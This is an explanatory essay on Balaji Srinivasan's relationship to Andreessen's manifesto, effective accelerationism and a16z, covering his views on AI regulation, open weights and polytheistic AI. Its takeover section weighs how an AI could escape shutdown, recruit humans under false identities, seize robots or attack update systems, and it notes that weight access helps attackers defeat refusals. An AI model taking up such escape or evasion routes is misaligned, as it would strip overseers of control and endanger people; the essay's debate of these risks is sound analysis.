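# Balaji Srinivasan's place among techno-optimists, effective accelerationists and the Andreessen Horowitz circle

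## Who Srinivasan is and what ties him to the three groups

Balaji Srinivasan is an American-born investor, entrepreneur and writer, known mostly for his work in cryptocurrency and his proposal to start new countries on the internet. His views on AI are close to those of a group of technologists and investors who want faster development and less regulation. The group has three overlapping parts: the readers and allies of Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", an online movement called effective accelerationism (e/acc), and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with the people around it. Srinivasan once worked for the firm and still appears regularly on its podcast. His links to the manifesto and to e/acc are much weaker than the closeness of their views would suggest.

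He trained as an electrical engineer at Stanford and in 2007 co-founded Counsyl, a company that sold genetic tests to prospective parents. In 2013 he joined a16z as a general partner, one of the people who choose the firm's investments. The same year he co-founded a bitcoin-mining startup that later became Earn.com. In 2017 the Trump administration considered him to lead the Food and Drug Administration. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase bought Earn.com for $120 million in April 2018 and made Srinivasan its first chief technology officer, a job he left in 2019. He published *The Network State* in 2022, launched his own venture fund in December 2023, and in September 2024 opened the Network School, a campus near Singapore for people interested in technology and in founding new communities. The Malaysian government shut the campus down in July 2026, and the school moved to Kazakhstan.

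Most of his other views depend on an idea from the book, the network state. A network state begins as an online community with a shared moral purpose. Its members learn to act together, pool their money to buy property in many parts of the world, connect those places through the internet, and finally ask existing governments for diplomatic recognition. A chapter heading in the a16z podcast episode *Balaji Srinivasan on The Network State* (Srinivasan and Smith, 2022) summarizes the order as "Cloud first, land last." By 2025 there were about 120 startup societies, his term for the early stages of a network state.

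### The manifesto

Andreessen co-founded the browser company Netscape in the 1990s and, with Ben Horowitz, a16z in 2009. On October 16, 2023, he posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on the firm's website. In it, Andreessen (2023) argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He says that because populations are shrinking in the developed world and resources are limited, only technology can sustain growth forever. He considers free markets the best way to organize technology and calls the combination the "techno-capital machine", a term he borrows from the philosopher Nick Land. He also endorses accelerationism by name, meaning the deliberate speeding up of that machine.

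He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture about 2% of its economic value, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1. The figure measures how the gains are split between inventors and everyone else. It excludes harms, which most of the dispute about AI is about.

In the manifesto's short section on AI, Andreessen calls the technology a "universal problem solver" that could prevent deaths from disease, car crashes and friendly fire. He concludes that slowing AI down will cause deaths, and that those preventable deaths are "a form of murder". This follows only if badly built AI would kill few people compared with the number who would die because of a delay, and Andreessen does not estimate how many it might kill. He lists "existential risk" first among the names of a "mass demoralization campaign" that he says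 has lasted six decades.

Andreessen puts that campaign first on his list of enemies, which he says are bad ideas and not bad people. His other names for it include sustainability, tech ethics, trust and safety, risk management and the Precautionary Principle (roughly, the rule that a new technology should be shown to be safe before it is used). He then lists statism, central planning, bureaucracy, monopolies, cartels, regulatory capture and the "credentialed expert worldview". He calls techno-optimism a material philosophy and not a political one, though he also wants America and its allies to be strong.

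The manifesto ends by recommending the work of 56 "patron saints." Srinivasan is not among them, but two e/acc accounts are, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. They appear first, above Ada Lovelace and Adam Smith, because names that start with a symbol are sorted to the top. Srinivasan's absence doesn't mean much, because the list leans heavily toward economists and authors, many of them dead and one fictional, and Horowitz is missing too.

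### Effective accelerationism

The movement is about a year and a half older than the manifesto. A pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced it in May 2022. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts that the first replies were a mix of approval, criticism and questions about what e/acc was. The name plays on effective altruism, the charitable movement that got many people to take up AI risk. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing and AI at Google and its parent company Alphabet, ran the account. He founded e/acc with a handful of other pseudonymous users, including @bayeslord. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the investor Joe Lonsdale introduces it as "a cultural counterforce to the degrowth and doomer movements". Doomers are people who expect AI to end in catastrophe.

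Verdon and @bayeslord set out the e/acc doctrine in notes they posted in July 2022. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory that matter in a steady flow of energy tends to settle into arrangements, including living things, that are good at absorbing the energy and giving it off as heat. They extend this idea to markets and civilizations, arguing that those that find and use more free energy (energy available to do work) grow, and the others lose ground to them. In their view, intelligence helps a civilization find energy, and capitalism is a way of coordinating intelligence, so AI and free markets continue a process as old as life. They therefore want humanity to raise its energy use by orders of magnitude, spread intelligence beyond the Earth, and stop trying to steer or slow the process centrally. They profess no particular loyalty to biology as the carrier of intelligence.

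Even if economies do drift towards greater energy use, that gives nobody a reason to want greater energy use. And England's theory is about driven physical systems, so applying it to companies and states is an analogy.

404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* treats Andreessen's manifesto as a formal write-up of a position that had already caught on among tech executives and Twitter posters. That seems right about the politics and the slogans, but Andreessen did not adopt e/acc's physics. He wants intelligence and energy to feed each other without limit, but he derives nothing from thermodynamics. He also insists that the techno-capital machine "may be the most pro-human thing there is". A reader could accept every line of his manifesto and still reject the e/acc view that it does not much matter whether the minds of the future are human.

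### The firm, its partners and its alumni

"a16z" can mean the company, the people who run it or the people who used to. The company manages at least $90 billion, and it lobbies and takes positions in its own name. In July 2026, for example, it signed NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter from businesses and trade groups defending open-weight models, which are AI models whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how the model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify.

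The partners, including Andreessen, Horowitz, Martin Casado and Erik Torenberg, publish under their own names. According to a notice beneath the manifesto, posts on the site are the views of individuals, not the firm. There is some reason to doubt that separation here, since Andreessen co-founded the firm and a16z re-aired his podcast discussion of the manifesto on January 1, 2026. Still, the notice is a reason not to assume that everyone at a16z endorses the manifesto.

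Srinivasan is an Andreessen Horowitz alumnus, as is Benedict Evans, a former partner who now writes a technology newsletter. Neither is bound by anything the firm signs today.

### Employment and money

Andreessen Horowitz calls Srinivasan a general partner in its text for *The Two Big Problems with Thomas Piketty's Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (Summers and Srinivasan, 2014), a podcast with the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers. Farnam Street's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2022) lists the post among his former ones. He had gone to Coinbase in 2018, four years before anyone coined "e/acc" and five before the manifesto. The job explains his friendships at the firm, but it isn't evidence that he accepted a doctrine nobody had written down yet.

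Coinbase was already in a16z's portfolio when it bought Srinivasan's startup and then employed him. a16z first invested in Coinbase in 2013 and by 2021 held the largest stake of any investor. The backers of Srinivasan's 2023 fund include Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, and the investor Naval Ravikant.

Srinivasan has one financial link to e/acc, an investment in Extropic, which Verdon founded in 2022. The company builds computer chips that use the random noise in electronic circuits for AI calculations, whereas ordinary chips spend energy suppressing it. When Extropic (2023) announced its first $14.1 million in funding on December 4, 2023, it listed Srinivasan among its angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. BetaKit's *Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic secures over $14 million* also names him. Neither source gives the size of his share.

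The investment shows that Srinivasan was willing to fund the founder of e/acc, but not what he thought of e/acc. The announcement does talk of "wielding the techno-capital machine", which is the manifesto's phrase, and it came within days of Forbes identifying Verdon as Beff Jezos. But it never mentions e/acc, and most of it is about physics and the founders' credentials. The other angel investors include Aidan Gomez of the AI company Cohere, Aravind Srinivas of the search company Perplexity and Scott Belsky of Adobe. Any of them, like Srinivasan, could have invested because they thought the chip might work.

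### Platform

His strongest current tie to the firm is its podcast, though he seems to have been absent from it for a long time after the 2022 episode on his book. VoiceRank, an automated and visibly incomplete index of podcast guests, shows a compilation of clips in December 2022 and then nothing from a16z until the summer of 2025. If that is right, he did not appear on the podcast in the months when the manifesto came out and e/acc was most talked about.

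He returned for three episodes in two weeks. On July 28, 2025, he joined Torenberg and Casado for a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2025), about whether people should picture AI as one god or many. Srinivasan and Torenberg (2025) discussed the quarrel between technology companies and the press on August 1, and Srinivasan talked with the investor Steven Sinofsky about mergers and AI on August 8.

The run in 2026 was longer, with seven episodes between late January and early June. The first was a16z's *Ben Horowitz and Balaji Srinivasan on Netscape and Network States* (2026), on January 28. a16z's *Balaji & Benedict Evans* (2026), on how technology disrupts industries, followed on February 6, and a16z's *Balaji and Dan Wang* (2026), on China and the United States, came a week later. In April he appeared twice to discuss trust in a world full of synthetic content. In a16z's *Balaji on Why AI Raises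 the Cost of Verification* (2026), he argues that AI makes things easier to create but harder to check, and a16z's *Balaji Srinivasan* (2026) covers cryptography as a remedy. On May 1, in *Balaji and Taylor Lorenz on AI and Media* (Jaffee, Srinivasan and Lorenz, 2026), he spoke with Lorenz, a journalist he had feuded with in public. The last episode was a16z's *Balaji and Steven Glinert on Network States, Supply Chains* (2026), on June 3.

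The seven episodes give Srinivasan a lot of airtime for someone who left a16z years ago, though the Horowitz and Evans conversations first ran on his own podcast and the firm only reissued them. None of the seven is billed as being about e/acc or the manifesto. The firm introduces him as an angel investor, entrepreneur and author, and its blurb for the Horowitz episode leaves open whether network states are "a curiosity or the next phase of governance".

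### Declared allegiance

Srinivasan and the founders of a16z have spoken warmly of each other in public. In a blurb for *The Network State*, Andreessen wrote that Srinivasan produced good new ideas at a higher rate per minute than anybody he had ever met, though he stopped short of saying that the book is right. In The Network State Podcast's *From Rule of Law to Rule of Code* (2026), a conversation for Srinivasan's annual conference, Srinivasan calls Horowitz a mentor and, "hopefully", a friend. Horowitz goes further than Andreessen in supporting the ideas themselves. He compares the network state to Netscape, because the parts of an online community already exist, in group chats and digital currencies, and somebody still has to put them together, as the browser did for the early internet. He also likes Srinivasan's idea of "special founder zones", thinly populated territories where a government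 would suspend many of its rules so that a company could build quickly.

Armstrong, Sinofsky and Tobias Lütke, who runs the e-commerce company Shopify, all praised the manifesto in October 2023. Srinivasan is not known to have commented on it at the time.

In November 2023, days after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, a16z sent him an open letter that objected to the order and defended open-source AI. Andreessen and Horowitz signed it, and the Press Herald names three other signers: Lütke, Amjad Masad of the coding company Replit and Arthur Mensch of the French AI developer Mistral. It is not established whether Srinivasan signed. Lütke and Masad both invested in Extropic alongside him, and Masad is a prominent supporter of the network state movement. These ties would make Srinivasan's signature unsurprising, but they don't show that he signed.

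There is also no record of Srinivasan calling himself an effective accelerationist. He has talked about the movement and once placed it between the United States and decentralized technology, but these comments don't show that he joined it. Lütke praised the manifesto, signed the letter and funded Verdon's company, but only the funding is certain for Srinivasan.

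## What they agree on: regulation, open models and AI takeover

On December 11, 2023, eight weeks after the manifesto and six weeks after President Biden's executive order on AI, Srinivasan discussed AI for more than two hours with the podcast host Nathan Labenz. In that interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Balaji Srinivasan on Polytheistic AI, Human-AI Symbiosis, and Prospects for AI Control*, he argues that AI regulation will do more harm than good, that developers should publish their models' weights, and that no AI will take over the world any time soon. These positions are also common among Andreessen's allies, the effective accelerationists and a16z. Labenz raises objections even though he was inclined to agree, describing himself as a techno-optimist libertarian "on just about every issue".

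### A software FDA

Biden's order told companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. A trigger of this kind is called a compute threshold. Srinivasan mocks it as the "640k of compute is enough for everyone" order, after a remark about computer memory that people wrongly attribute to Bill Gates. The order didn't stop anyone from training a larger model, as long as they reported it. His argument is about what such a rule turns into:

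1. The US government cares about controlling AI and not about making it safe. Social media weakened the people who run Washington, and they want to prevent a repeat.
2. A rule that starts small sets a precedent. The first income tax forms were simple and only the very rich had to worry about them.
3. So the threshold will fall and the rules will multiply, until developers need permission to release software, as drug companies need it from the Food and Drug Administration. He calls the result a "software FDA".

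He thinks people who worry about AI safety are unintentionally helping this along, and compares them to Lenin's "useful idiots". He also considers Washington too weak to control AI abroad but still able to stifle it at home. He therefore thinks regulation would give the lead to China and to developers whom neither government can control.

a16z reached a similar verdict on Biden's order in its open letter of November 2023, and the e/acc founders object to central steering of any kind. But the firm usually says that the law should police harmful uses of AI and leave development alone, which assumes a government that can police them competently. Srinivasan doesn't assume that. He can imagine a government that would regulate AI well, he says, but "it wouldn't be this government".

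He had made much the same argument about drugs years earlier. In a tweet he later deleted, he wrote, "For every thalidomide, many dead from slowed approvals." Thalidomide was a sedative that caused thousands of birth defects around 1960. Regulators face a scandal if they approve a harmful drug but usually face nothing if they delay a good one, because nobody can name the patients who would have lived. HCPLive's *Trump Meets With Controversial Silicon Valley Figures on Potential FDA Jobs* quotes another of his tweets, which calls *Dallas Buyers Club*, a film about smuggling unapproved AIDS drugs, "a good start".

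These views almost got him a chance to run the agency. He met Donald Trump in January 2017, and the transition team confirmed, according to The Hindu, that it was considering him and Jim O'Neill, a former health official, for FDA positions. Citeline's *Trump Meets With Two US FDA Commissioner Candidates; Third Still Lurking* noted that Scott Gottlieb was still in the running. Srinivasan's tweets disappeared after reporters noticed the meeting, and Endpoints News' *Libertarian ideas on FDA deregulation threaten biotech* soon reported that he might be out of contention. Trump chose Gottlieb to run the agency.

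Andreessen makes the thalidomide argument about AI when he equates slowing it with murder. Fortune (2023) asked in reply whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and pointed to the lives AI could end. The second objection is harder to answer. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and doctors can stop prescribing it. If AI could cause harm on the scale of a pandemic, the deaths it might cause have to be weighed against the deaths from delay. Srinivasan puts the deaths from AI close to zero, so his case against regulation depends heavily on his argument that an AI takeover is unlikely.

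Both men's favorite example is nuclear power. Srinivasan says that fear-driven rules in the 1970s left America with nuclear weapons but without cheap nuclear energy. He blames the standard that radiation exposure must be "as low as reasonably achievable", because any savings on a reactor can then be spent on more safety, until nuclear power costs as much as other energy. Andreessen blames the Precautionary Principle, which came largely out of West German policy on air pollution, though he says it was invented to prevent civilian nuclear power. Stricter rules did raise the cost of American reactors, but utilities also cancelled them because interest rates rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected. The example shows that safety rules can stifle a useful technology, but it's weak evidence that the government only wanted control.

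His other example is COVID. He says the US government funded the work in Wuhan that created the virus, a claim he calls "credibly alleged". American research money did reach the Wuhan Institute of Virology, but nobody has proved that the virus came from there. If he is right, officials paid for dangerous research and failed to supervise it, which is a reason to distrust them but also a reason to have somebody check such research before it starts. He credits the private sector with the vaccines, but the US government spent billions of dollars on them in advance, and the FDA authorized the first ones within a year of the outbreak.

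As for the slippery slope, nobody had lowered the threshold in Biden's order by the time Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. California reused its threshold of 10^26 in a law on frontier models later that year. The European Union chose a lower one, 10^25, but its law requires risk assessments and paperwork, not permission to release a model.

The Trump administration then proposed something close to a software FDA anyway. Anthropic's Mythos models were unusually good at finding security flaws, and in May 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said that new AIs should come out only once "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* points out that Trump's own officials had once mocked the idea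 of government review before release. Trump called off a signing ceremony at the last minute because he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order, according to Görgen's *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (2026). He signed a milder version on June 2. It gave the government up to 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the earlier draft, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

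The review is formally voluntary. The order says that nothing in it authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, cited this clause when critics feared an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) notes that the same section sets up much of what a mandatory system would need. By June 26 the practice looked less voluntary, because the administration had cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls this a de facto licensing regime.

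People outside Srinivasan's circle also distrust the regulator. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that an FDA for AI would probably punish companies out of political favor. In *When dreams for AI sanity come true*, Marcus is thrilled by the order, having recommended FDA-style checks to the Senate in 2023, but he doubts that this government is acting in the public interest.

Srinivasan was right that a modest-looking federal rule could become a check that new models have to pass, but wrong about how it would happen. The threshold he worried about was scrapped without ever changing. He had expected "blue America" to do the regulating, but a Republican administration with a venture capitalist as its AI adviser imposed the check within weeks, after one company's models alarmed it. Emergencies seem to matter more than precedents. His income tax example fits this pattern better than his own theory,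 since it took the Second World War to make most American workers pay the tax.

### Open weights

The argument for open models begins with a weakness of neural networks. Researchers can often find adversarial inputs, which are designed to make a system fail, such as a picture that any person would see as a giraffe but the software labels a dog. Labenz told Srinivasan that no known design reliably resists them. He mentioned the group FAR AI, which had beaten a superhuman Go program with a strategy that any good human player would easily defeat.

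Srinivasan drew from this what he called a conjecture, that "open weights means safety". Someone who has a model's weights can calculate how its output changes with each small change in the input, and use that to search for an input that breaks it. If every model has such inputs, the public can always find the "power words" that make an open model shut down, so the model isn't omnipotent.

The first step is sound, since attacks are generally easier when the attacker has the weights, but the rest is weaker. You would have to get the AI to read the words, and a hostile system running on somebody else's computers needn't read your messages. You would also need the right weights, because anyone can retrain an open model, and an input that breaks the original may do nothing to the altered copy. Access to the weights also helps people who want to misuse the model, because they can search for inputs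 that defeat its refusals. Labenz raised this last problem just before Srinivasan stated his conjecture.

Srinivasan also claims that wide distribution is good in itself: "if everybody has 1, then nobody has an advantage on it". He extends this balance-of-power argument to whole cultures in his forecast of polytheistic AI, in which many AIs keep one another in check. The argument works best when everyone who has the weapon also has something to lose from retaliation.

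Labenz objected with Srinivasan's own example. He asked whether, if a couple of government laboratories let a pathogen escape, we should respond by sending a pathogen lab to every home in the world. Srinivasan conceded that one option being bad doesn't make its opposite good, and said you might have to go down the list to "option G" to find a good one. He then went back to arguing that the US and Chinese governments were an extremely bad option, without saying what option G was or whether the home labs would be safe.

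His brief remarks about pathogens earlier in the conversation don't help him much. He said that humans are very good at fighting off new viruses because evolution has prepared the immune system for them, but he also said that the two governments were responsible for killing millions of people with a new virus.

The record of open models up to that point supported his view. Labenz himself thought Meta's release of Llama 2 had been good for safety, because it let outside researchers study how a capable model works internally. He worried about later, stronger models. *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake* (Lambert and Xu, 2026) still defends open models as safe and good for growth, citing the long record of open-source software. But programmers can read and fix source code, while nobody can yet read a model's weights that way.

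Some technology investors now expect any bad news about AI to become an excuse for a ban. When a detailed article described alarming AI behavior inside OpenAI in August 2026, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya warned that people would use it to "shut down open source", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chamath Palihapitiya warns an OpenAI safety story will be used to shut* (2026). He may be right, but that doesn't affect whether the article was accurate, and he himself called it "extremely meticulous".

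a16z also has money at stake. Startups that build on open models don't have to pay OpenAI or Anthropic for every query, and the firm invests in a great many startups. It also led a €385 million funding round for the open-weight developer Mistral in the same month as the Labenz interview. On the other hand it owns shares in OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, so its interests don't all point the same way.

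Open weights pose a more awkward problem for accelerationists, because they may slow AI development. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, argued in July 2026 that open weights reduce investment in computing. A company that publishes its weights has to compete with everyone else who can run the same model, so it can't charge much more than the cost of running it and has less reason to spend billions on training the next one. Gold (2026) wants to use open weights to slow AI down. In *An open letter to Dario*, he asks Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to support a law that would require companies to release the weights of any model they offer to the public.

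NVIDIA apparently isn't worried, since it sells the chips and published a letter defending open weights that same month. It may expect cheap models to increase overall demand for chips. But if Ball is right, people who want AI to be open and to advance as fast as possible will have to choose between openness and speed.

### The case against takeover

Srinivasan told Labenz that he was working on "a long thing" about the limits of AI with Martin Casado and "Vijay", evidently Vijay Pande, the founder of Folding@home. Casado and Pande were both general partners at a16z. The piece would have been the closest thing to a joint statement on AI risk by Srinivasan and people at the firm. No published version has turned up, so The Cognitive Revolution interview is the best guide to its argument.

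Part of the argument is mathematical. In a chaotic system, tiny errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the errors double every day, measuring the starting point a thousand times more accurately extends a useful forecast by only about ten days. So a superintelligence couldn't plan every move in advance, even if it thought for the equivalent of a million years. It also couldn't forge a digital signature without the private key, the secret number that produces it, unless it could solve equations that mathematicians believe are infeasible to solve.

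The chaos argument correctly rules out an AI that foresees everything. But an AI could do a great deal of damage without that ability, just as human generals and criminals do without being able to predict turbulence.

Srinivasan's argument about AI takeover depends mostly on how an AI could physically kill someone. He keeps asking "What is the actuator?", meaning the thing that would do the killing. He sees two possibilities, a robot or a human acting for the AI.

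To survive without people, an AI would need robots that could mine ore, build data centers and generators, and defend those facilities against attack. Srinivasan estimates that this would take hundreds of millions of internet-connected robots. They don't exist, and by the time they do, he expects different owners to hold different private keys, so that no AI could seize all the robots at once.

Human helpers are unreliable. Each of them can gain or lose from the plan, so a group of n people has 2^n possible combinations of winners and losers, and in most of those somebody has a reason to defect. A robot has no interests of its own and does as it is told. An AI with a thousand human followers must keep them all happy. If it does, Srinivasan says, the result is a cult or a terrorist cell, which governments know how to fight.

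Finally, people can turn an AI off. Apple, Google and Microsoft can send an update to a billion devices, so a few executives working together could probably wipe out an AI that spread like a computer virus. Srinivasan says Bitcoin is the closest thing to a program nobody can turn off, and that it survives only because millions of humans keep it going.

That example complicates his defense of open models. An off switch works best when a few companies control the machines, but open weights put copies on machines that no company controls. If enough people wanted to keep a dangerous open model running, it would be hard to shut down, much like Bitcoin.

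Andreessen reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. In a June 2023 essay, he argued that AI is code that people own and control, and that expecting it to want to kill anyone is a category error. Srinivasan's argument would hold even for an AI that hated us, because it concerns the AI's means rather than its motives. The e/acc founders are less interested in ruling out takeover because they feel no special loyalty to biological minds.

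Labenz's main reply was that humans have driven most species to extinction by taking over their habitats, not by hunting them. He described a future in which AIs run more and more of the economy, communicate with each other in forms people can't read, and gradually make humans unnecessary. Srinivasan agreed that something like this was likely, at least in the sense of massive economic disruption. But he treated it as a matter of job losses, which he considers part of the "normal world". This seems to me to be their real disagreement.

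Srinivasan's argument is about an AI that has to seize robots from people who resist it, whereas in Labenz's scenario people build the robots and hand over control because it is profitable.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that many people wrongly dismiss the danger because they find a rogue AI implausible. He sees the basic problem as the power a superintelligence would confer, along with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. On this view, an ordinary person with a laboratory could carry out the harm, and the AI wouldn't need to hypnotize them. Srinivasan's points about robots and off switches don't help against such a person, and spreading powerful models widely makes it more likely that this person has access to one.

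Srinivasan's point about cryptography holds only while the particular scheme remains unbroken, and he allows that an AI could forge a signature if it could "break certain math". In 2022 two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, found an attack that broke SIKE, a candidate for a US standard on quantum-resistant encryption, in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack doesn't affect the signatures that protect Bitcoin. But Castryck and Decru found it without any help from AI, so an AI that was very good at mathematics might break other schemes.

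The off switch looks less secure than it did in 2023. The Brennan Center notes that Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in April 2026, can identify security flaws in software. Srinivasan's off switch depends on Apple, Google and Microsoft keeping control of their update systems, and an AI with these skills might attack those first. But the same model can help defenders find and patch the flaws, and he is counting on defenders who search the internet "with torches and searchlights".

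Srinivasan's reasoning about defection also assumes that the humans know who they are working for, but someone hired online by an AI using a false name wouldn't know that.

None of this gives an AI the robots to mine ore or keep a data center running, so that part of Srinivasan's argument stands. But he told Labenz that there might be enough connected drones in "5 or 10 or 15 years", so it might hold only until the end of 2028. After that, his argument would depend on the private keys.

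## Where he differs: the nation, the number of AIs and the role of humans

In his case against an AI takeover, Srinivasan concludes that different owners will hold the keys to the world's robots. He has a definite idea of who those owners will be, and it conflicts with a16z's goals.

### Three spheres

In his 2023 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Srinivasan says that American dominance lasted from about 1991 to 2021 and that three spheres of technology will replace it. He expects American companies to work under American rules and Chinese companies under Chinese rules. Everyone who won't take orders from either government, he says, will build a decentralized, global sphere out of cryptocurrency, open models and social media that nobody can censor. He labels the three NYT, CCP and BTC, after The New York Times, the Chinese Communist Party and bitcoin.

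He expects both China and the decentralized sphere to compete strongly with America. The Chinese government can make its whole population supply data, for instance by paying people $5 in digital yuan for a small task, and Chinese cities put robots on the street faster because they have less regulation. The decentralized sphere will have money. He calculated that if bitcoin reached a few hundred thousand dollars, between a third and a half of the world's billionaires would owe their fortunes to cryptocurrency.

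It can also ignore copyright. Srinivasan wants India to build a "generic AI" industry like its huge generic drug industry, which grew during the decades when the country refused to grant patents on medicines themselves. Developers would train models in India on every book, song and film, and Hollywood would have to sue them in Indian courts. He cites Spotify as a precedent. The record companies destroyed Napster but had to negotiate with Spotify because it was a European company with real customers.

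Distance from the copyright owners has mattered less than Srinivasan thought. American developers trained on pirated books too, and when authors sued Anthropic, it settled in 2025 for $1.5 billion and carried on. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed giving developers the access he wanted, but not for free. They could train on any lawfully obtained work without permission, as long as they paid royalties.

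The spheres overlap. Apple is on the border between American and Chinese technology because it makes its products in China, and Srinivasan places e/acc "on the boundary" between American and decentralized technology. He didn't explain why, but presumably he meant that its founders work in North America and support open source, which isn't tied to any country. He talks about the decentralized sphere as his own side, which would make e/acc close to his camp but not the same as it, though that is an inference from one sentence in a two-hour conversation.

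He is clearer about Silicon Valley, which he expects to split. One part, "US tech", wants to "ban TikTok, build military equipment" and thinks of itself as American. He says this is fine, but that the United States and China have only about 20% of the world's people, and that the internet is for "everybody else who wants actual global rule of law". Blockchains would provide that law by enforcing property rights and contracts across borders.

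a16z has put its money on US tech. Its American Dynamism practice, which it launched in 2022, invests in companies that serve the national interest, in fields such as defense, aerospace and manufacturing. When the firm raised $15 billion in January 2026, it set aside more than $1 billion for the practice, and Horowitz described a16z's mission as making sure America wins the next hundred years of technology. Andreessen had written in June 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that "China wins global AI dominance". Srinivasan counts the decline of Washington among the main trends of the age, and he doesn't ask anyone to reverse it.

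Srinivasan invested in Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons for the American military and is also one of a16z's best-known defense investments. He may have just expected it to make money, but somebody who thought it wrong to arm the United States wouldn't have invested. His disagreement with a16z therefore seems to be about which side will matter most, not about whether American companies should build weapons.

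The decentralized sphere's biggest problem is that it has no territory. A blockchain can transfer tokens, but it can't physically enforce ownership of land or buildings. Training a large model also takes chips, electricity and buildings, all of which are in some country. Srinivasan knows this, and told Labenz, "If you're really serious about technology, you need your own sovereignty." His Network School is far from having it, since it now depends on an agreement with Kazakhstan. The decentralized sphere also hasn't trained a leading model. It mostly runs on weights that companies publish, and the best of those come from China, whose AI he had expected to be "ultra centralized".

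### Many gods

Srinivasan describes a polytheistic balance of power in which each culture would pay for and run its own AI. An AI might appear as Jesus or as Lee Kuan Yew, Singapore's first prime minister, and know the whole history of the people who consult it. Engineers would maintain it, much as priests maintain a temple and still believe in the god. He expects several such AIs in the United States alone, and suggested that Elon Musk's Grok might become "Red AI" while OpenAI and DeepMind remained "Blue AI".

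The idea also fits the network state. As described in the July 2025 conversation on the a16z podcast, each community uses AI as its oracle, cryptocurrency as its law and the social network to hold it together, and adapts all three to its own culture.

Srinivasan thinks people who fear a single all-powerful AI have inherited the fear from religion, and he calls their thinking "Abrahamic". He compares the God of the Bible, who turns Lot's wife into a pillar of salt, to the AI in a well-known thought experiment that is told to make paper clips and turns everyone into them. He says Indians are used to many gods and find decentralization more natural. He adds that secular people who want the government to control AI have merely replaced "GOD" with "GOV".

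This is a clever remark about imagery, but where an idea came from doesn't tell you whether it's true. The usual argument for a single dominant AI doesn't depend on religion. It is that an AI able to improve itself could turn a small lead into a large one. The Chinese researchers Yi Zeng and Ya-Qin Zhang signed the 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Polytheists also tell stories about power being turned against whoever granted it. In one Hindu myth, Shiva gives the demon Bhasmasura the power to burn anyone to ash by touching their head, and Bhasmasura immediately tries to use it on Shiva.

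Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum and shares Srinivasan's taste for decentralization, has a better objection. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) says that trying to keep Ethereum "polytheistic" has made him think a balance among many AIs would be unstable. More than 70% of the network once ran on a single program, Prysm, and its share fell below 45% only because people worked to reduce it. Superintelligent AIs would be harder to balance, because the strongest could pull ahead quickly and leave nobody able to restrain it. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, agrees, because information economies are often "winner-take-all or winner-take-most".

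So far, Srinivasan's view that there will be many AIs has held up better than his critics' views. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are close together in the lead, and Chinese developers are some months behind. His idea that AIs will divide along tribal lines has held up less well. The three leaders are American companies that sell similar products to the same customers, and nobody has to choose between them by religion or politics. They compete as ordinary firms do, and that competition could end in a monopoly.

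Andreessen writes of one "techno-capital machine", and *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* reproduces a passage in which the e/acc founders look forward to a "technocapital singularity". Neither phrase means a single AI. Andreessen's machine consists of competing companies, so it could produce as many AIs as Srinivasan envisages. The two men seem to differ over who benefits. Andreessen thinks the machine eventually makes everybody richer, whereas Srinivasan expects a war of the gods with losers, and forecasts "total meltdown for Blue America".

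a16z presented Srinivasan's July 2025 conversation with Casado and Torenberg in his own terms, as a shift from "monotheistic visions of a singular AGI" to polytheistic ones. Casado offered an engineer's reason to doubt that an AI could be all-powerful: AIs are computer systems, with the limits of computer systems, and people are too quick to treat them as persons. If he is right, it makes no more sense to talk about many AI gods than about one, though this is an inference and not something Casado is known to have said.

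The episode also spends nearly five minutes on a "polytheistic counterargument" about convergence and specialization. a16z doesn't say who raised it, and Torenberg isn't known to have taken a side. The worry about convergence is presumably that developers everywhere use similar methods and much the same internet text. A model from Delhi may therefore turn out a lot like one from San Francisco, in which case there could be many AIs without many distinct gods.

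### Amplified intelligence

Srinivasan says AI should stand for "amplified intelligence", because it makes its user smarter and can't survive without people. He argues that people have depended on their tools for hundreds of thousands of years. In his account, cooking let our ancestors do part of their digestion outside the body, clothes replaced fur and tools replaced claws, and each change freed energy for a larger brain. When Labenz imagined an AI as capable as Elon Musk that anyone could copy, Srinivasan replied that the result would be 20 or 30 more human Musks, "just a bunch of smarter humans on the planet".

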